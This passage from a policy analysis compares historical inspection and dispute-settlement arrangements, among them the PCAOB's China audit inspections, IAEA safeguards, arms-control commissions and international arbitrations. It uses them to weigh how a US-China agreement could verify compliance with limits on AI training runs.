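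The two sides signed a memorandum in 2013 and began a pilot inspection in 2016, but the PCAOB judged the access insufficient and the effort stalled, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Auditing Agreement and Issues for Congress* (2022). In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required American markets to stop trading the companies concerned if China blocked inspections for three years in a row. In 2021 the PCAOB formally found that China was blocking inspections. The affected auditors had audited 191 companies worth about $1.9 trillion.

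On 26 August 2022 the PCAOB signed a protocol with China's securities regulator and finance ministry. They kept the text secret, reportedly at China's request, and each side gave its own account of it. CFO Brew's *The US and China say they've reached agreement on audits* (2022) noted that the Americans claimed "sole discretion" over choosing the targets, while the Chinese regulator said the two sides would "communicate and coordinate in advance". The Congressional Research Service found several more differences between the two accounts.

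| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing audits | PCAOB picks any audit it likes | Both sides communicate to plan inspections |
| Interviews | Direct access to the audit firms' staff | Chinese officials take part |
| Papers | Complete, with "view only" rules for sensitive items | Chinese authorities obtain and transfer them |
| Sending data out | No restriction | Chinese data and privacy laws apply |

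China's regulator also described the deal as one between equals, in which each country could inspect relevant firms in the other, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2022).

The inspections took place in Hong Kong because China required it. The PCAOB's *FACT SHEET* (2022) reports that more than 30 staff worked there for nine weeks between September and November. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen from the mainland and PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) in Hong Kong, and examined eight audits. They started with five, added one at each firm after learning about work the firms had done for other auditors, and added the eighth when one firm disclosed new information on the first day. They deliberately included the kinds of audits China had previously withheld, such as those of large state-owned companies.

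The PCAOB reported that it read thousands of unredacted pages, got every interview it asked for, and received two large batches of documents on time. Yiu reports in *US regulators complete inspection of US-listed Chinese firms' audit records* that Beijing had never before let such records leave the mainland for inspection. In December the board declared its access complete and withdrew its finding of obstruction, which stopped the countdown to delisting.

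This account comes from the inspectors, who wanted to announce a success, so it needs outside support, and the results provide some. The PCAOB's 2023 reports found deficiencies in seven of the eight audits, including all four at KPMG and three of the four at PwC. If the Chinese authorities had staged the visit, the reports would presumably have found fewer deficient audits. That November the board fined three Chinese firms and four auditors a total of $7.9 million, having never before fined a China-based firm more than $50,000, according to Williams (2023), in *Chair Williams Statement on the PCAOB's Enforcement Orders Against China-Based Firms*. Most of the money came from two PwC firms, where more than a thousand people had shared answers to internal training tests. Williams, who chaired the board, attributed those two cases directly to the 2022 inspections.

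But cheating on a training test is not a state secret, so the fines show only that China let the Americans find embarrassing things about accountants. They don't show what would have happened if an audit file had touched on something Beijing really wanted to hide. The inspectors were also judging the auditors' work, not the companies being audited. And two weeks before the protocol, five big state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, had announced that they would voluntarily leave the New York exchange.

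A second round of inspections followed in 2023, again in Hong Kong, and covered about a dozen companies, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB renews inspections in China as tensions mount*. By the end of that year's fieldwork, the PCAOB had inspected firms that audited 99 per cent of the relevant companies by market value.

American doubts have since returned. Senator Rick Scott's office objected that the deal lets the Chinese government control access to auditors and withhold some kinds of information. In February 2026, Securities and Exchange Commission chair Paul Atkins told senators that a newly appointed board would examine whether access was "robust", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Chinese Auditor Oversight Set for Renewed Scrutiny Under Atkins* (2026). *US SEC's Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance* (Roland, 2026) reported suspicions that China was gaming the agreement.

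The arrangement was still working that October, when the PCAOB's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China. China Economic Review's *US top auditor visits China for inspections* (2026) reported that he watched his inspectors at work in Shanghai and met the head of the securities regulator in Beijing. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) ("PCAOB conducts audit inspections in Shanghai, chairman observes") reported that he was the first head of the PCAOB to visit the mainland. Inspections had moved from Hong Kong to Shanghai in four years, a larger concession than most official statements about it suggest.

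### Checks on exported technology

The other American inspectors in China come from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. They carry out end-use checks, which are visits to see whether a foreign buyer exists and is using American technology as it said it would. Some checks take place before the bureau grants an export licence and some after the goods arrive. Under a 2004 understanding, China's commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials accompany the inspectors.

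This lets the ministry stop a check without refusing it, simply by not setting a date. In *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), the Bureau of Industry and Security complained of host governments that left requests unanswered or put off scheduling. In such cases, the bureau first puts the buyer on its Unverified List, which slows exports to that buyer and adds paperwork. The rule, which took effect on 7 October 2022, added 31 Chinese organisations to the list, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory, and removed nine that had since passed a check.

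It also introduced a harsher penalty. If a government persistently failed to cooperate, a company could now be put on the Entity List even if the company had done nothing wrong. Listed companies need a licence for American goods that others can often buy freely. Removing a company is harder than adding one, because the officials who run the list need only a majority vote to add a name but a unanimous vote to remove it.

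Under a memorandum issued with the rule, if a check had not happened within 60 days of the request, the bureau would start the process of adding the buyer to the Unverified List, according to JD Supra, a legal publisher. If the check had still not happened after another 60 days, the bureau would start the process of adding the buyer to the Entity List. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explained that for parties already on the Unverified List, the second period began the day the memorandum was issued. They therefore had until early December.

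Checks increased. The bureau soon removed another 27 organisations from the Unverified List after verifying them, according to *US Commerce Department Adds Dozens of High Tech Chinese Companies*. But the Commerce Department still put Yangtze Memory on the Entity List that December because it thought the company's chips might reach the blacklisted firms Huawei and Hikvision. From Beijing's perspective, letting inspectors in could clear a company of one suspicion without protecting it from others.

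The bureau rarely publishes the results of single visits, so outsiders mostly follow these checks through companies' movements on and off the lists, and it is hard to say how well the checks are going in 2026. A related episode suggests that China's technology companies are no more open than before. In July a delegation from a US congressional commission toured Beijing, Shanghai and Hangzhou but failed to get meetings with some of the leading firms, according to Wang Su's *The Uninvited Inspectors* (2026), published on a Chinese state news site. The refusal isn't very surprising, since the commission had no right to inspect anything and had called for tighter export controls a year earlier.

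### Chemical weapons, and a ship in the Gulf

In the summer of 1993, American intelligence reported that the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter, was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. China denied it. After weeks of argument, with the ship waiting at sea, China agreed to a search in the Saudi port of Dammam. Saudi officials searched the ship with advice from American experts and didn't find the chemicals. The United States accepted the result but would not apologise. This was the kind of false alarm that an honest party has to fear, and the involvement of a third country gave both governments a way to end the dispute.

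Earlier that year both countries had signed the Chemical Weapons Convention, and they ratified it on the same day in April 1997. Its inspectors, who work for an international organisation in The Hague, visit declared weapons sites and ordinary chemical factories, and both countries have received them regularly. The inspectors also monitored the destruction of the American stockpile, which ended in July 2023.

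Much of their work in China concerns weapons that the Japanese army left behind in 1945. Japan must pay for destroying them and supply the equipment, while China provides access and helps with the digging. Japan has estimated that one site, at Haerbaling in the north-east, held more than 300,000 shells. The destruction has missed several deadlines, the first in 2007. China has had good reason to welcome the inspectors, because they check whether Japan is keeping its promise.

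The United States accepted the convention with conditions that a Chinese negotiator would know well. The Senate insisted that no sample taken in the United States could go to a laboratory abroad, and a 1998 law lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. The convention also gives members a stronger tool, the challenge inspection, which lets one state demand a search of any site in another at short notice, but no government used it in the convention's first 25 years.

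Similarly, both countries have let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect civilian nuclear plants, but only those on a list that each government draws up itself and that leaves out anything of military importance.

China was much less accommodating about the origins of Covid-19. It let an international team into Wuhan in early 2021, but that July it rejected a World Health Organization plan for a second phase, in which inspectors would have audited laboratories and looked for evidence that China was at fault.

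### China's own mediation body

In May 2025 China brought 33 states together in Hong Kong to sign a convention founding the International Organization for Mediation, which opened there that October. The United States did not sign. The organisation helps governments, companies and investors negotiate settlements. Its mediators can suggest terms but cannot impose them, and participation is voluntary.

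The mediation body is a better sign of what China wants from dispute settlement than China's speeches about international law. China chose a seat on its own territory and a procedure in which it can refuse at every stage. But it has also accepted a stronger process at the WTO, where it has defended trade cases before panels that can rule against it without asking for its consent again. The mediation body's record is too short to show whether a rival would bring it a serious dispute. Even if one did, mediators could not establish whether a hidden training run had taken place, because they have no power to demand evidence.

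### Leverage or design?

The United States and China have similar records. Both have accepted inspections of commercial records, civilian plants and weapons they had agreed to give up, but have refused to let outsiders judge current disputes over force or territory. The United States has been more willing to go before judges, so long as it agreed to the particular case or treaty, while China has preferred agreements between ministries, with its own officials present. When either country let inspectors in, it kept some control over where they went or what they could take away.

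China may have opened its audit files because its companies would otherwise have lost access to American investors. If so, the terms hardly mattered, because any reasonable protocol would have been enough. Williams credited the "leverage" that Congress had created, and the Congressional Research Service thought the 2020 law had probably prompted the deal.

The timing is consistent with penalties making the difference. The 2016 pilot failed when there was no penalty, and the 2022 inspections succeeded when delisting was due to start in 2024. The end-use checks are a cleaner comparison because the visits worked much as before and the main change was the 60-day clock. But China was also easing its Covid restrictions by December 2022, so the clock may not fully explain the result. Nicaragua and the Philippines had strong legal cases but no way to penalize a great power for ignoring them.

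Still, leverage does not explain the particular terms China accepted. The threat of delisting was greatest in August 2022, yet Beijing held out for inspections in Hong Kong, a role for its own officials in interviews, and secrecy about the text. Washington apparently accepted those terms because its inspectors still chose the audits and saw whole files. If either side had insisted on all its demands, delisting might well have gone ahead, and the departure of the five state companies suggests that China was prepared to accept some delistings. Because the texts are secret, outsiders cannot compare the 2022 terms with those that failed in 2016, so any judgment of how much the threat mattered relative to the terms is partly a guess.

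The Chemical Weapons Convention was designed to put pressure on countries to join. Members may not trade certain chemicals with countries that stay outside, and American chemical companies lobbied for ratification partly because of this restriction. It applied to every country outside the treaty, which made it easier to accept than a law aimed at one country.

In AI, the obvious American lever is chips. To use it as Congress used delisting, Washington would have to promise to relax export controls if China admits inspectors, and then do so, just as the PCAOB withdrew its finding once it had access. But the controls also serve other purposes, such as slowing China's military and its AI companies, and Washington was still tightening them in November. If the controls would stay in place whatever inspectors found, Beijing would gain little by letting them in.

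China would need leverage of its own to get its inspectors into American data centres, and it has some in rare earths, the metals used in magnets and many electronic parts. In October 2025 it announced sweeping controls on their export, then suspended most of them within weeks as part of a trade truce. A bargain would also need a regulator on each side with the knowledge and authority to carry it out. The audit deal had these, but Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* found that neither government yet has such a regulator for advanced AI.

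## Setting the mandate: who finds facts and who declares a breach

The American audit board that inspected Chinese firms both gathered the evidence and declared whether China was obstructing that work. In arms control, rivals have usually kept for themselves the power to declare a breach, and often the power to find facts too. A new body's mandate, the written terms that set what it may do, has to specify who finds facts and who declares a breach.

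### Commissions of the two parties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972, restricted defences against nuclear missiles. Each government watched the other with its own satellites and sensors and decided for itself whether the other was complying. It could raise concerns in the Standing Consultative Commission, where delegations from the two governments met in private. The commission had no outside chairman and no inspectors, and it could settle a complaint only if both delegations agreed. *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control* (Podvig and Woolf, 2019) reports that later treaties set up similar commissions, which resolved numerous technical problems.

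A government gives up very little by joining such a commission. It has to hear the other side's questions, but it can reject any conclusion it dislikes. It can also back down in private. In the 1970s, Soviet delegates complained that shelters American crews had put over missile silos during construction blocked the view from space. The Americans replied that the shelters were there to keep out the weather, and in 1977 they cut them to about half their size.

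Many American complaints concerned conduct that the ABM Treaty did not clearly allow or forbid, such as Soviet use of an air-defence radar during a missile test. The two governments responded by writing agreed statements that defined the unclear terms, including "testing in ABM mode", according to *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000).

A later commission was more flexible still. START, the 1991 treaty that cut long-range nuclear weapons, barred both sides from adding warheads to an existing type of missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new missile, the RS-24. Inspectors were supposed to be able to tell a new type from an old one by sight, but they could not tell these two apart. So the commission agreed that Russia would paint a distinctive mark on the launcher and attach a red box to the missile's container. Podvig and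 Woolf thought the RS-24 would normally have counted as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, because it let Russia deploy hundreds of extra warheads. Washington chose not to pursue the matter. The compromise kept the treaty going but did very little to uphold the limit on warheads.

The commission under the ABM Treaty had failed to settle a more blatant case. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, so that neither side could use them to guide interceptors over its own territory. In the early 1980s the United States detected a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. When the Americans raised it in the commission in 1983, the Soviet delegates said it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

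The Soviet government kept to this answer for six years, although some of its officials knew it was wrong. In an internal note of December 1986, published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev wrote that the radar contradicted the treaty. In August 1988 the foreign ministry's arms control chief, Viktor Karpov, privately conceded to an American negotiator that the radar was in the wrong place, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State* shows that the Americans treated the expert talks that followed as separate from the commission. In September 1989 Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to dismantle the radar, after American officials had reportedly warned that the Senate might not approve START otherwise.

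Outside inspectors might not have settled the Krasnoyarsk radar dispute any faster, since nobody disputed where the radar stood or which way it faced, and three members of Congress had visited it in 1987. An outsider could have made more difference to the Soviet counter-complaint about new American radars in Greenland and Britain, because a commission made up only of the two parties has no neutral member to point out that both have a case. Stefanovich (2020) thought the counter-complaint deserved more attention, and Podvig and Woolf also saw some technical merit in it, but the Soviet Union gained nothing from it.

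Politics also affected how the Americans used the commission. They made the Krasnoyarsk charge public shortly after Ronald Reagan announced a missile defence programme that was itself incompatible with the treaty, and the charge helped them answer the programme's critics. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that Reagan's administration downplayed the commission, which had been busy under Jimmy Carter. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* that Richard Perle, an assistant defence secretary, called the commission "a technical forum to deal with ambiguities" and thought the real problem was violations.

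The worst failure came under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the United States told Russia it suspected a breach. But the treaty's commission did not meet on the matter until late 2016, and the United States did not name the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia denied the charge and made complaints of its own. The right to inspect had lapsed in 2001, and the two governments never agreed on the basic facts. The United States withdrew, and the treaty ended in August 2019.

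New START, signed in 2010, gave its commission much better information. The two sides exchanged data and inspected each other's bases under rules detailed enough to specify that inspectors could bring flashlights and "two rolls of adhesive tape", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*. The commission still stopped meeting after October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an assessment that Russia "may" have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. Inspections would have given the United States a better chance of finding out whether it had.

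New START expired on 5 February 2026. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's main limits for another year, and Trump had called this a good idea, but the United States never formally replied, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). In Shenzhen that November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. No negotiations on limits were under way by December, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

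A commission of this kind would be the easiest body for Washington and Beijing to accept, and it could help clarify definitions. But because its talks would be private, outsiders could not easily tell that it was deadlocked until one side stopped attending.

### A network that supplies data

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 gives some of the fact-finding to an international organisation in Vienna, rather than leaving it all to rival states. The organisation coordinates around 300 stations and laboratories worldwide, which detect tremors, sound waves in the sea and air, and radioactive particles. Its data centre works out where and when each event happened, then sends the recordings and its analysis to member states. The centre can filter out events that look like ordinary earthquakes, but the treaty leaves governments to judge whether a country has tested a bomb.

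Technical evidence can clear an innocent state. In August 1997, American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test after a tremor near Russia's Arctic test site. Seismic recordings placed the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometres from the site, and by November the CIA had accepted that it was not a nuclear explosion.

A dispute in February 2026 showed the limits of the arrangement. The United States accused China of having secretly tested a nuclear weapon in June 2020, and China denied it. The organisation reported that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two tiny tremors, 12 seconds apart, on the day of the alleged test. The network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more. These tremors were far smaller, and the data alone could not show what had caused them. Neither government changed its position. The treaty allows inspectors to visit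 a suspicious site if 30 of the 51 members of an executive council agree, but only once the treaty is in force, and neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

A member gives up control over the raw record. Nobody needs its consent to record an event, and it cannot withdraw a recording that a hundred other governments have already received. The organisation is also less open to charges of bias than a court, because it doesn't accuse anyone. In return for giving up control of the record, governments can interpret the same data differently for as long as they like.

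An AI agreement could give both governments the same power and network readings from declared data centres. The readings might show that a data centre had run at full capacity for two months, and the governments would then judge whether it was training a model. However, the readings would come only from places where the host had allowed instruments, because a computation, unlike an explosion, does not shake the ground in other countries.

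### Inspectors who report to a political board

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can formally find a state in breach of its inspection agreement. It divides the work between inspectors and governments in roughly these steps, set out in UNIDIR's *IAEA Mechanisms to Ensure Compliance with NPT Safeguards* (2020):

1. Inspectors compare a state's declarations with their own measurements and with other information, such as satellite images and tips from foreign intelligence. They call a mismatch a discrepancy.
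2. If it involves a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, roughly enough for one bomb (8 kilograms of plutonium, for instance), they class it as a possible anomaly and tell the Director General. Blocking the inspectors is also an anomaly.
3. The state gets a chance to explain.
4. If concerns remain, the Director General can report them to the Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit. The report can describe failures without using the word "non-compliance".
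5. The Board decides whether there has been non-compliance and whether to send the case to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

North Korea's case went through all of these steps in about a year. It declared its nuclear material in 1992, and inspectors found inconsistencies in its account of separating plutonium. North Korea could not explain them and refused a special inspection. The Board declared the inspection "essential and urgent", and North Korea refused again. On 1 April 1993 the Board found it in non-compliance, with China voting against.

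Under the standard inspection agreement, the IAEA Board can act when inspectors cannot rule out that nuclear material has gone to weapons, so it did not have to prove that North Korea was building a bomb. According to Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, the drafters wrote this rule because they expected that proof of such a diversion would rarely be available. Without the rule, a guilty state could protect itself by shutting out the inspectors. Carlson reads the rule as also requiring the Board to hear the state's explanation and to think diversion more likely than not, unless the state has refused to cooperate.

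Up to 2020, eight cases had reached the Board.

| State | What came to light | Board's response |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991 | Undeclared nuclear activities | To the Security Council for action |
| Romania, 1992 | Laboratory work in 1985, disclosed by a new government | To the Council for information only |
| North Korea, 1993 | Plutonium discrepancies, refused inspection | To the Council for action |
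| Libya, 2004 | Over a decade of enrichment work, disclosed by Libya | To the Council for information only |
| South Korea, 2004 | Small enrichment and plutonium experiments | No report to the Council |
| Egypt, 2005 | Repeated failures to declare material and facilities | No report to the Council |
| Iran, 2005–06 | Many undeclared activities | To the Council for action |
| Syria, 2011 | Probable reactor, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | To the Council for action |

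The IAEA's founding statute does not define non-compliance, as Fisher and Mayhew (2023) point out, which leaves its Board a lot of room for politics. Carlson counts six findings of non-compliance, while UNIDIR counts only four as outright non-compliance and treats Romania and Libya as cases the states had already corrected. Goldschmidt, in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, asked why the Board had not reported South Korea and Egypt. Carlson answers that misunderstandings and weak national oversight can explain a failure to declare material, and that the Board was satisfied nobody had diverted any.

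I find this only partly convincing. Romania's experiment was also small and self-reported, yet its case went to the Council. The Board could blame a fallen dictatorship without offending anyone in power, whereas referring South Korea would have embarrassed the sitting government of an American ally.

Disagreement can also slow the Board down. Inspectors found processed uranium at the Syrian site in 2008, but Board members disagreed about what to do and made no finding until June 2011. A finding that passes can still be weak or open to misuse. The Board found Iran in breach again in June 2025 by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to OODA Loop's *UN nuclear watchdog board finds Iran not complying with obligations*. Alvira warned in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that people could mistake such a finding for proof of a secret weapons programme.

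A state under this system grants access and also lets other governments judge its conduct in a vote it may lose. A copy of the system for the United States and China would be flawed because either could veto the last step in the Security Council. A board with only those two members would deadlock even earlier.

### A commission of inquiry for one incident

On the night of 21–22 October 1904, Russian warships on their way to fight Japan opened fire on British trawlers at the Dogger Bank, a fishing ground in the North Sea. Their officers thought they had seen Japanese torpedo boats. In ten to twelve minutes the Russians sank one trawler, killed two men, wounded six, and hit one of their own cruisers. Britain was Japan's ally, and there was talk of war with Russia.

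France proposed an international commission of inquiry, according to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case*. The Hague Convention of 1899 had introduced this procedure for disputes "involving neither honour nor essential interests" (quoted in the chapter *Inquiry*). The Dogger Bank dispute hardly fit that description. The convention limited a commission to stating facts and left both governments free to decide what followed from them (text in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library).

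Britain and Russia gave their commission a wider task. The *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (UK Treaty Series, 1904) asked it to report where responsibility lay and how much blame attached to British and Russian subjects or those of other countries. The mention of other countries mattered to Russia because it avoided presuming Russian guilt. Newspapers in the New Zealand archive Papers Past reported a change to the text after a dispute over the commission's scope. The two governments promised to supply evidence only as far as they "may find possible".

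Five admirals, from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria, met in Paris and decided by majority. In the translation that Choate (1905), in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*, sent to Washington, most of them found that there had been no torpedo boats and that opening fire "was not justifiable". The Russian disagreed. All five accepted that the trawlers had done nothing hostile, and that the Russian commander had tried to stop his ships from firing on boats he recognised as trawlers. They ended by declaring that their findings did not discredit his military qualities or his humanity. (Another Russian admiral had passed the same trawlers a little earlier, turned a searchlight on them and sailed on.)

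The commission reported on 26 February 1905, and Russia's ambassador paid £65,000 within a fortnight. The fishermen had claimed more than £103,000, but Britain had reduced the sum, according to a contemporary report in Papers Past. The British prime minister confirmed the payment in Hansard (1906) and put the government's costs for the commission at about £8,000.

Russia had consented to this inquiry, helped write its questions and placed an admiral on it, and the polite ending made the result easier to accept. Russia also badly needed to avoid a second war. But the commission's independence was under strain. Papers Past's *The North Sea Outrage* describes how a supposed forecast of a pro-Russian verdict caused an outcry in Britain, even among people who accepted that the country was bound by the result. Commissioners in that position may be tempted to make their findings less clear to keep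 the peace.

Requiring both sides to consent to each inquiry works only when both want one. Russia could not have hidden a sunken trawler and two dead fishermen, so refusing would have looked like an admission. But a government that has secretly trained a forbidden model can deny that anything happened and refuse an inquiry, as China refused the second phase of the Covid investigation.

### Binding arbitration

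An arbitral tribunal can decide both what happened and what the loser owes. In 1872 arbitrators in Geneva ordered Britain to pay the United States $15.5 million for damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate warships that British yards had built or fitted out. Britain paid. The two governments had agreed in 1871 on the rules the arbitrators would apply, although Britain denied that all of them had been law during the American Civil War.

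In arbitration, a government gives up the final decision, so control over which question the tribunal decides matters a great deal. A tribunal can avoid deadlock by voting, but the loser may ignore the award, as China did over the South China Sea. Automatic jurisdiction would produce more rulings in AI disputes, and probably more defiance. When both governments agree on the facts and dispute only what a clause means, it is better to require their consent to each case.

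### Why keep the two jobs apart

A government that cheats in secret will not consent to an investigation afterwards, so the body's right to collect evidence has to be automatic, whatever the governments decide about rulings. They could give the body a standing power to investigate but no power to declare a breach. Each government might find that easier to accept, because it would not be promising in advance to obey a ruling on its own security.

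Separating fact-finding from declaring a breach also protects the investigators. If they announce that a government has committed a breach, that government will treat them as opponents, and they will still need it to grant access for later inspections. Olli Heinonen wrote in a UNIDIR paper that no member state had openly challenged the IAEA inspectors' technical findings in the eight cases, even when governments disagreed about what to do. This seems too generous. Heinonen used to run the IAEA's inspections, and Syria, for one, denied that the bombed building was a reactor. But most governments on the Board could oppose punishment without disputing a measurement, which gave them less reason to attack the inspectors.

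The objection to having politicians declare a breach is that violators escape while the politicians hesitate. Syria was not declared in breach until three years after inspectors took samples, and South Korea never was. The problem is worse in a two-party agreement, because the accused can veto the declaration.

Letting experts declare the breach would not have solved the gravest of these cases, North Korea. The Board found against it quickly, and it still tested a bomb in 2006. The pressure had to come from states, whoever declared the breach. The argument for letting experts declare a breach is stronger for smaller breaches, because a public verdict may embarrass a government enough to make it change course.

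Precise questions can narrow the gap. For the company that pauses a training run and later resumes it, the mandate could require investigators to report by a fixed date how much computation the company used before and after the pause, and whether it resumed from the saved model. They would send the same report to both governments, without a vote on its release. If the company or its government kept them out, they would have to report that they could not verify compliance, as under the IAEA's rule.

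The governments could still argue over whether this was one run or two unless the agreement had defined "run". With a good definition, the numbers would settle most cases, much as the absence of torpedo boats had largely settled whether the Russian fleet should have opened fire. The agreement would also need to fix what the other side may do next. A paper in the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1981–1988* shows that American officials in the 1980s had to work out for themselves whether the Krasnoyarsk radar was a "material breach", the kind that can justify suspending a treaty, and whether to declare one at the coming treaty review. An AI agreement could instead let a government suspend its own limit if, 60 days after the report, the other side had neither corrected an excess nor let the investigators in.

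## Choosing the people who decide

Even a well-drafted definition of a training run would leave some cases unclear, and neither the United States nor China would let the other's officials decide them alone. Rivals in that position have usually each appointed some of the judges and given neutral judges the deciding votes.

The United States and Britain tried an early version in the Jay Treaty of 1794. It set up two boards of five, with two members from each country. If the four could not agree on a fifth, each side proposed a name and they drew lots. The London board, which heard claims over seized ships, drew John Trumbull, an American painter, and awarded Americans more than $10 million. The Philadelphia board, which heard British merchants' claims for old debts, drew an Englishman. The American members there kept losing votes and walked out in 1799. The rules required someone from each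 side to be present, so the work stopped. Britain then halted the London board until the two governments settled the debts for £600,000 in 1802.

Drawing lots between two partisan candidates will always select a partisan. In the traditional form of arbitration, as Posner and Yoo describe it, each state names one arbitrator and those two choose the third together.

Mosk (1988), who had served as an American appointee on a tribunal with Iran, defended keeping partisan arbitrators in *The Role of Party-Appointed Arbitrators in International Arbitration*. They know the laws and customs of the side that chose them, so they can make sure the neutral arbitrators understand its arguments. Their presence may also help the loser accept the result.

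Lawyers disagree about how partisan such members may be. European practice expects every arbitrator to be independent. In American labour disputes, the union's member and the management's member often act openly as advocates, and a New York court held that an appointee may be partisan "but not dishonest." Mosk also quoted a view among some American lawyers that party appointees need not be independent in disputes between very different cultures, such as the United States and China. That view has some merit, because neither government would believe the other's appointee was neutral, and a rule requiring neutrality would mostly give each side grounds for challenging the other's choice. Rules against secret contacts and deliberate delay would be easier to enforce.

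### The Alabama arbitration

The *Alabama*, the warship that gave the Geneva arbitration its name, was built at a shipyard in Birkenhead. American diplomats sent the British government evidence that the ship was for the Confederacy, but it left in July 1862, on what its builders called a trial trip, before the order to detain it arrived. Over the next two years it captured more than sixty Union vessels.

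Under the Treaty of Washington of 1871, five people decided the American claims over Confederate warships built in Britain. President Grant named Charles Francis Adams, who had been the American minister in London when one of the ships, the Alabama, escaped. Queen Victoria named Sir Alexander Cockburn, the Lord Chief Justice. The King of Italy, the President of Switzerland and the Emperor of Brazil named one each. If any of these three had failed to name someone, the King of Sweden and Norway would have done so instead. The treaty required the five to decide whether Britain had used "due diligence" to stop the ships.

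The arbitration nearly collapsed before the arbitrators considered the claims about the ships. The Americans also wanted compensation for the prolonging of the war, which could have come to more than a billion dollars, and the British government threatened to pull out. In June 1872, at Adams's suggestion, the arbitrators announced that international law gave no basis for such claims, and the American government dropped them. The Americans would have found the suggestion much harder to accept if it had come from Cockburn.

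In September all five arbitrators held Britain responsible for the *Alabama*. They also held it responsible for the *Florida* by 4 to 1 and for the *Shenandoah* by 3 to 2, with the Brazilian appointee joining Cockburn in the last vote. Cockburn refused to sign the award and wrote a furious dissent of more than 200 pages, but ended it by urging the British people to respect the decision because their government had freely agreed to be bound by it. Britain paid the $15.5 million the following year.

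Britain had reasons to pay no matter who the arbitrators in Geneva were. It could afford the sum, and as the largest shipping power it had the most to lose if neutral countries built raiders for its enemies. A later case under the same treaty is a slightly harder test of the method. Three commissioners had to decide what the United States owed for fishing in Canadian waters. The two governments could not agree on the third commissioner, so Austria-Hungary's ambassador in London named Maurice Delfosse, a Belgian diplomat the Americans had already objected to. In 1877 Delfosse and the British commissioner set the figure at $5.5 million. The American commissioner dissented, and many in Congress thought the amount absurd, but the United States paid.

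### The Iran–US Claims Tribunal

The best modern example is the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which grew out of a hostage crisis. In November 1979 Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran, and the United States froze Iran's assets. The two governments negotiated through Algeria, which recorded their commitments in two declarations in January 1981. Iran freed 52 hostages, the United States released most of the assets, and both agreed to send a large set of commercial claims to the tribunal in The Hague. They excluded the most contentious subject, and according to the tribunal's *Introduction*, it cannot hear claims over the seizure or detention of the hostages.

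The Government of Algeria's *Claims Settlement Declaration* (1981) gave the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal nine members. Iran and the United States each had 90 days to appoint three, and those six then had 30 days to agree on three more and choose one of them as president. The president could send a case to the full tribunal or to a chamber of three, with one member appointed by each government and one chosen jointly. The two governments split the costs equally.

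For deadlocks, the declaration borrowed the UN's standard arbitration rules, which kept either government from stopping an appointment at any stage by doing nothing. If the six could not agree on a neutral, an appointing authority would choose. If the governments had not agreed on that authority, the head of the Permanent Court of Arbitration would name one. The authority would normally send both sides the same list of candidates. Each side would strike out the names it opposed and rank the rest, and the authority would choose from the names left on both lists. If there were none, it would use its own judgment.

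The six judges appointed by Iran and the United States agreed on the first three neutrals, two Swedes and a Frenchman. Within months Iran accused one of the Swedes, Nils Mangård, of bias and tried to remove him. Charles Moons, the president of the Dutch Supreme Court, became the appointing authority and rejected the challenge. Iran challenged other judges over the years. Caplan's *Iran-US Claims Tribunal Reports* collects challenges to two later neutrals and to Charles Brower, an American appointee. Those challenges went to another Dutch judge, Willem Haak, and Brower kept his seat.

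Relations among the arbitrators were sometimes dreadful. In a filing explaining why he had refused to sign some awards, the Iranian appointee Shafeiei (1983) accused fellow arbitrators of "lies, hypocrisy and duplicity". He directed most of his anger at the French neutral arbitrator, a former head of France's highest court. On 3 September 1984 Shafeiei and another Iranian member, Mahmoud Kashani, physically attacked Mangård at the tribunal's entrance. The tribunal's work nearly stopped for several months. The United States challenged both men, and Iran replaced them. The tribunal survived partly because Iran was willing to do this, and partly because the rules let two members of a chamber issue an award if the third would not sign.

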